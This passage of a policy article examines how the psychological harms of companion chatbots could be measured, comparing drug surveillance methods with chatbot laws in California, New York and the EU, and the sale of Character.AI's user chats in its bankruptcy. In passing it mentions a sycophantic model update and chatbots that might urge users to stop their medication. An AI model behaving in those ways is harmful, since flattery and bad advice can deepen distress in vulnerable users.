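The comparison is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the vaccine prevented miscarriages. Most miscarriages happen early in pregnancy, and many of the women were past that stage when they got the vaccine. Doctors may also have avoided vaccinating women who were unwell. Both sources also had gaps. People were less likely to report a miscarriage that came long after the vaccination, and the linked records were more likely to include women vaccinated at a doctor's office than at a school or workplace.

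The formula can be misleading when numbers are tiny. For one of the two vaccines, for example, the only voluntary report was of a case that was also among the 25 in the linked records. Because that one report matched, the formula estimated the total at exactly 25, with a confidence interval from 25 to 25, as if the linked records had missed no cases.

### From a few reports to two million patients

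The FDA can follow up reports with its Sentinel System, which analyses insurance claims and other health data held by partner organisations. Regulators call this active surveillance because they search for cases in a defined population, although nobody questions the patients.

By July 2023, the FDA had received reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people taking GLP-1 drugs, such as Wegovy, which treat diabetes and obesity. It first examined the existing clinical trials, but each had too few cases to give a clear answer. It then pooled 91 trials with 107,910 patients and found no increased risk compared with a placebo (FDA, 2026).

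The trials could not show what happened in ordinary use, so the agency also compared 1.16 million people with diabetes who had started a GLP-1 drug with 1.08 million who had started another type of diabetes drug. FDA's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* reports that, after adjustment for other differences, there were 1.13 cases of intentional self-harm per 1,000 people a year with the GLP-1 drugs and 1.22 with the others. The hazard ratio, which compares the two risks over time, was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.81 to 1.08. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with an increase in risk of much more than 8%.

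In January 2026 the agency asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts from three of the drugs. The reports had been worth investigating, and it took two and a half years to find that they did not reflect an increased risk.

Insurance claims miss untreated self-harm and most suicidal thoughts, the subject of many of the reports. But a comparison does not need a complete count. If claims capture half of all self-harm in both groups, the ratio between the groups stays the same. Likewise, to find out whether a chatbot causes psychosis, researchers need to capture the same share of cases among users and non-users, even if that share is small and unknown. They need to know the share only to work out how many people have been harmed.

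An insurer knows who collected which drug and when, but not who used a chatbot or when. The company that runs the chatbot has a record of that exposure but doesn't know which users went to hospital. To run a study like the FDA's, somebody would have to link the two sets of records, with users' consent or strong privacy protections. Users who consented might also differ from those who refused.

### Which method suits which harm

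A rough estimate from a random sample can be far more useful than a large number of complaints. Mengesha and colleagues advise against giving any estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. An estimate from complaints alone could easily have a range that wide, because nobody has measured what share of cases complaints capture. The two-stage sample in the first example gives a total between about 1,300 and 5,900, even though it included only four unflagged cases.

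At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and how often people saw violating content, which suggests that complaints are a poor guide to trends. But a random sample would probably miss a new harm that affected a few hundred users, while one detailed complaint could reveal it.

The table compares the methods for detecting psychological harms from chatbots. "Need for insight" means how much the method depends on harmed people recognising that something is wrong.

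| | Complaint logs | Classifier flags | Surveys | Follow-up studies | Clinic records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Delay** | Days for sudden harms; months or never for slow ones | Minutes after the user types something revealing | Weeks | Months to years | Weeks to years after the harm begins |
| **Cost** | Low | Low to scan, high to review by hand | Moderate; high with interviews | High | Low to search notes, moderate to ask every patient |
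| **Denominator** | Number of users known, but not the share who would complain | All active users | People invited and people who answered | Everyone enrolled | Patients, few of whom have a recorded history of chatbot use |
| **Need for insight** | High, unless relatives can complain | Low | Moderate; lower with specific questions or a relative's answers | Moderate; lower when researchers compare repeated answers | Low once the person is there, but someone has to seek help |
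| **Proof of cause** | Weak, unless the harm is almost unknown without the product | Weak for the harm; good for what the chatbot said | Weak without a comparison with non-users | Strongest with random assignment, but rarely large enough for rare harms | Moderate for single cases; better if linked to records of use |
| **Harms it suits** | Sudden, obvious or unforeseen ones, such as threats or the loss of a companion | Suicidal crises and delusions that users write about | Lost sleep, withdrawal from other people, emotional dependence | Gradual changes that are fairly common, such as growing dependence or isolation | Psychosis, mania, suicide attempts and the worsening of an existing illness |

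## Who is obliged to look, and who has reason not to?

A developer could estimate harm fairly well by interviewing a random sample of its users, but hardly any law requires this. Most duties in chatbot laws are passive, meaning that a company must report what it happens to learn but doesn't have to investigate, as it would under an active duty.

The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills in US state legislatures this year, 16 of which became law. The table sorts the main duties in two California laws, New York's law on AI companions and the EU's AI Act, with US drug law for comparison.

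| Law | In force | Report what you learn | Go and find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | No report, but companies must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts | Nothing |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026; reports from 1 July 2027 | A yearly count of crisis referrals | Nothing |
| California's Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Mostly from 1 July 2027 | Accept reports from third parties; keep some chats about self-harm | Assess risks to children before each major release |
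| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Serious incidents | Test the model and assess its risks |
| US drug law | Power to order studies since 2008 | Serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days | Carry out any study that the regulator orders |

### Counting referrals in California

California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) requires companion chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service and to report yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must give the number of referral notices the operator issued in the previous calendar year and describe its protocols on suicidal thoughts, and it may not include anything else.

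A count of notices doesn't show how many people saw them, since 10,000 notices could mean 10,000 users who saw one each or 500 who saw 20 each. Readers also can't turn the count into a rate, because the report leaves out the number of users. An operator could also halve the count by making its classifier less sensitive, even if its users were just as distressed.

These reports will mainly show how often companies display a notice. Governor Gavin Newsom expected more, saying in a 2025 veto message quoted by the California Legislature that they would help policymakers understand how companion chatbots might affect mental health.

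The July 2025 version of the bill would have required operators to collect better data. They would have had to count the conversations in which they detected suicidal thoughts and the times the chatbot itself had raised the subject, according to the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion Chatbots* (2025). The second count would have been especially useful because it measures what the product does and depends less on how distressed its users already were. That version also required regular independent audits.

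The committee warned that the counts might violate the constitutional right to free speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court had blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and moderate hate speech and misinformation. The final version of SB 243 omits the two counts and the audits.

California also doesn't know how many operators it has. The California Legislature's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* cites an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in use worldwide and notes that new ones keep appearing. Without a list of operators, the state cannot tell which ones have failed to report.

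The law probably covers assistant products. It defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities, such as meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, but ChatGPT has many other uses.

### What Adam's Law adds for children

Newsom signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator must assess the risks to children, including severe psychological harm, before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The operator must also summarise its test results, explain its methods and reduce any risk it identifies.

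This is an active duty, but it concerns the product more than its users. A company can meet it by running simulated conversations. The duty applies only to updates that materially change how the chatbot works or performs. OpenAI expected its sycophantic update of April 2025 to be subtle, so a company in the same position might decide that it didn't need to do an assessment.

The law requires operators that admit children to test, with representative samples of children and parents, whether people can find and use their safety features. The first test is due by 1 January 2028, and operators must repeat it every two years. They don't have to ask whether the children are sleeping or still seeing their friends. Since they must recruit a representative sample anyway, a page of questions about specific harms would add little to the cost.

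Operators must also let third parties report incidents involving children, and the state's attorney general must set up a public complaint system by 2028. Both channels are passive, but they would help people like the mother in Utah who could not find a phone number for OpenAI. They also let relatives report problems that the user does not recognise.

Independent auditors must check operators' compliance by 2029. Companies with yearly revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. This exemption probably covers most companies that make only companion products. The public will see a high-level summary of each audit, while the attorney general will receive a longer summary and can demand the full report only for cause.

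Earlier drafts would have let more people see the evidence. One would have required the attorney general to publish a yearly report on the audits (CalMatters, 2026). Another, from April 2026, would have required the attorney general to set up a process for qualified researchers. Legislators removed both provisions.

### How far European law reaches

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. These include any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious harm to a person's health. The definition does not mention mental health, but the voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 does. Developers that sign the code agree to send a first report within 10 days of learning that their model was involved in a death, or within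 15 days if it was involved in serious harm to physical or mental health.

A suicide or a hospital admission for psychosis could qualify. Dana's lost sleep and friendships probably would not. Her certainty about the coded messages would qualify only if someone connected it with the chatbot and told the developer. The code asks developers to look for incidents in sources such as news reports, social media and research papers, and to make it easy for users to report them. It therefore tends to miss the same harms that complaint logs and incident databases miss.

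The duty also falls on the company that develops the model. A small firm that builds a companion app on someone else's model may receive all the complaints but have no duty under Article 55 to pass them on.

The Act is stricter about systems it classes as high-risk. Article 72 requires their providers to collect performance data "actively and systematically" for as long as the system is in use. But a chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it offers friendship, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

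### What US federal agencies have done

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they run chatbots that act as companions. Among other things, the FTC asked how the companies measure, test and monitor negative effects before and after release, especially on children.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Commission demand information from a company without waiting for complaints or first accusing it of breaking the law. However, a company that has never asked its users about harm can truthfully answer that it has no data on it. These inquiries can also be slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024, after the products had changed.

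The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has stronger powers over a smaller group of products. On 6 November 2025, its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed mental health devices based on generative AI, including what evidence they should need before approval and how to monitor them afterwards. The agency had not authorised any such device by then. A product is legally a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. A chatbot sold for conversation or general help usually falls outside that definition, even if thousands of depressed people confide in it.

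The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider funding long-term, multidisciplinary studies of how chatbots affect individual users and public health. Public funding would avoid some of the conflicts of interest that arise when a developer studies its own product, but researchers would still need the developer's records to know who had used which product.

### Which parts of drug law could carry over

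Since 2008 the FDA has been able to order a company to study a serious risk of a drug already on sale. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the agency must first find that adverse event reports and its own surveillance of health records will not be enough. To require a clinical trial, it must also find that a study without random assignment will not be enough.

The same steps could work for a chatbot that makes no medical claim. If complaints suggested that a companion chatbot was keeping users from sleeping, a regulator could first check the company's records, then order a survey of users and non-users. It would order a randomised trial only if the survey left the cause unclear. The regulator would not need to approve chatbots before they go on sale to do any of this.

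Other parts of drug law fit chatbots less well. A drug's formula rarely changes and a prescription records the dose and date, but a chatbot's behaviour can change within hours, and two people using the same version may have very different conversations. A regulator would therefore need companies to keep dated records of each version and of who used it.

The biggest legal difference between drugs and chatbots is the government's leverage over a company that refuses to run a study. The FDA has strong leverage because drug companies need its permission to sell their products. No US agency licenses general-purpose chatbots, so Congress would have to pass a new law that grants the power to order studies and sets penalties for refusing.

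### Why a company might prefer not to know

Suppose two companies have identical chatbots, each with a million users, of whom 1,000 are harmed. The first company relies on complaints and hears from four of those people, at the invented capture rate of 0.4% used earlier. The second pays for interviews and correctly estimates that 1,000 users were harmed. If both companies publish their figures, the second company's product looks 250 times as dangerous.

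A company's findings can also become evidence in court. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege in their complaint that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides are using records that exist only because the company scanned and kept his conversations.

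State officials have made a similar argument against Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI. In a court notice quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they say the company marketed its product as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". It would be harder to accuse a company of knowing about such risks if it had never looked for them.

The clearest example of the incentive comes from social media. In a 2020 Meta study, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to court filings by US school districts that Reuters covered in November 2025. The filings allege that Meta then stopped the research and did not publish it. Meta says it ended the study because the method was flawed. Whoever is right, lawyers can now quote the study against Meta, a risk that competitors avoid if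 they never run such a study.

Some provisions of Adam's Law may strengthen this incentive. An operator must notify parents and preserve a child's conversations if it knows that those conversations caused the child to die or seriously self-harm, so an operator that never finds out avoids these duties. The maximum penalty per affected child is $5,000 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. For 10,000 affected children, the maximum would be $50 million or $150 million, and an internal survey could help a prosecutor argue for the higher figure.

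### Why looking early can still pay

Merck's painkiller Vioxx is the standard example of the danger of waiting to investigate a possible harm. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking an older drug. Merck argued that the older drug protected the heart. Another trial, designed to test whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps, later found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and Merck withdrew it in September 2004. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the US lawsuits. A trial designed in 2000 to measure heart risk might have given an answer years earlier, when fewer people had taken the drug.

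OpenAI acted much faster with its sycophantic update, before anyone had used that version for months. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s only in 2025, after parents and lawmakers had raised concerns (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). It settled several lawsuits over self-harm and suicide in early 2026 and filed for bankruptcy in October. The lawsuits may not have caused its failure, but they show that a company can face claims for harm whether or not it has measured that harm.

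People outside the company that made Vioxx could find the harm it caused. By August 2004, researchers led by an FDA scientist had used a large health insurer's records to link the drug to heart attacks. Outsiders can't do this with a chatbot, because only the company knows who used it. An AI company that declines to look for harm therefore has little reason to worry, as a drug company would, that someone else will look.

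The argument for early detection is also weakest for slow harms. A dramatic failure soon reaches the newspapers, so a company gains by finding it first. Dana is unlikely to sue over two lost friendships, so a company that thinks only about lawsuits has little reason to look for such harms.

Lawmakers could change these incentives by, for example, borrowing from US consumer product law, which already deals with deliberate ignorance. Manufacturers must report a potentially serious hazard within 24 hours of learning of it, and the regulations treat a company as knowing whatever it would have known if it had taken reasonable care. A similar rule for chatbots would make ignorance a poor defence.

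Another option is to require every large operator to run the same survey in the same month. No company would stand out for looking, and a regulator could compare products. Congress could also limit the use of survey results in court, as it did in 2005 for certain safety reports by hospitals. That would encourage honest research, but it could deprive harmed users of the evidence they need. A compromise would protect the survey results while leaving chat logs and complaints available to the courts.

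### Reporting schemes and recalls

Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which began in 1964 after the thalidomide disaster, collects reports of suspected side effects of medicines in one place. Doctors and patients can both report, and they don't need to prove that the medicine was the cause. A similar scheme for chatbots would give people one place to complain and let a regulator compare reports about different products.

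For this to work, the form would have to ask which product and version the person used, when they started using it, and when the problem began. Relatives should be able to use the form too. California's complaint system could become such a scheme if the attorney general designs it well.

The objection to an official reporting scheme is that it would still be passive and would probably miss most harm, as drug reporting schemes do. A regulator could mistake few reports for little harm, so a scheme is most useful when somebody also has the power and money to investigate the reports.

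A developer can replace a faulty model overnight, far more easily than a manufacturer can recall a million heaters, but it's less clear when a regulator should order a developer to do so. If the regulator had to prove harm first, the recall would come too late for most psychological harms. If a cluster of complaints were enough, a company could be forced to withdraw a good product after a week of negative press.

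Withdrawing a product can also cause harm, as some users' reactions to losing GPT-4o suggest. A recall order for a companion product could therefore require the company to make changes gradually where the danger allows, and to survey users before and after. But the recall should not wait for a survey if a chatbot is urging people to stop taking their medication.

### Access for independent researchers

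Giving independent researchers access to a company's data would make it harder for the company to avoid learning of harms. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a model. Since October 2025, vetted researchers have been able to request non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society, including serious harm to mental well-being. The European Commission designates these services because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The rule does not cover a chatbot that the Commission has not designated, however many people use it.

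Full access to conversations would be the most useful to researchers and the most intrusive, but many questions require less. A company could send a random sample of its users an invitation to a university study, without giving the university their names. Users who agreed could share their usage records and answer questions about harm. The researchers would have a denominator for estimating how common harms are, the company would not see individual answers, and nobody would have to read the conversations of users who declined.

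Such a study would still depend on the company drawing the sample honestly. An auditor could check this by rerunning the sampling code. Researchers would also need the right to publish without the company's approval, because otherwise studies that found no harm would be the easiest to publish.

### The case for narrower rules

Critics of these laws argue that broad rules can take useful products away from the people they help. In 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill that would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He supported its aim but objected to "such broad restrictions" on conversational AI. Almost any chatbot could produce a harmful reply, so a company might have complied by excluding everyone under 18, including some who, earlier surveys found, have no one else to talk to.

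This is a stronger argument against bans and design rules than against a duty to measure, since anyone who believes chatbots do more good than harm should want a study that could show it.

Cost is a better objection to such a duty, because a survey large enough to find a rare harm costs about the same whether a company has a million users or a billion. A regulator could require companies with tens of millions of users to fund large studies, and let small companies join a shared survey run by a university. Exempting them altogether, as the audit rule does until 2032, could leave out the products that people use most intimately.

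### When the company holding the records fails

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026. The assets for sale included the private chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). Each chat was linked to the user's profile and to data such as an IP address. The records also included risk scores for users the company had flagged.

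This collection would be very valuable to a researcher because it shows who used the product, what the chatbot told them and whom the classifier flagged. That combination also makes it dangerous if misused, since a buyer could in principle look up which named users had written about suicide.

On 27 October the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman. Three days later the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, then signed a $10 million contract. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the chats would move without users' further consent and that promises about their privacy would end when the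 sale closed.

Forty-two attorneys general objected on 23 November, pointing out that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete data when users asked, and could pass the data on. The bidder was also anonymous until the judge made the company name its backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

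Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says the buyer will keep the platform running and existing users will keep their chat histories. It also says the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

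Excluding the children's accounts protects them from this buyer, but the statement leaves open whether the company will keep or destroy those records. If it destroys them, parents and researchers may lose the only evidence of what the chatbots told those children. Adam's Law will require operators to keep certain conversations about self-harm for three years, but that duty begins on 1 July 2027, six months after the planned sale.

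A bankruptcy court could ask an independent custodian to hold a sealed copy of the conversation records. Families could request their own child's conversations, courts could order the release of others, and researchers could use the records of people who agreed. Someone would have to pay for secure storage, and creditors would prefer that the money go to them.

The list of accounts is also worth keeping because researchers could use it to write to a random sample of former users in 2028 and ask how they have been since. Without the list, they could reach only the people who come forward.
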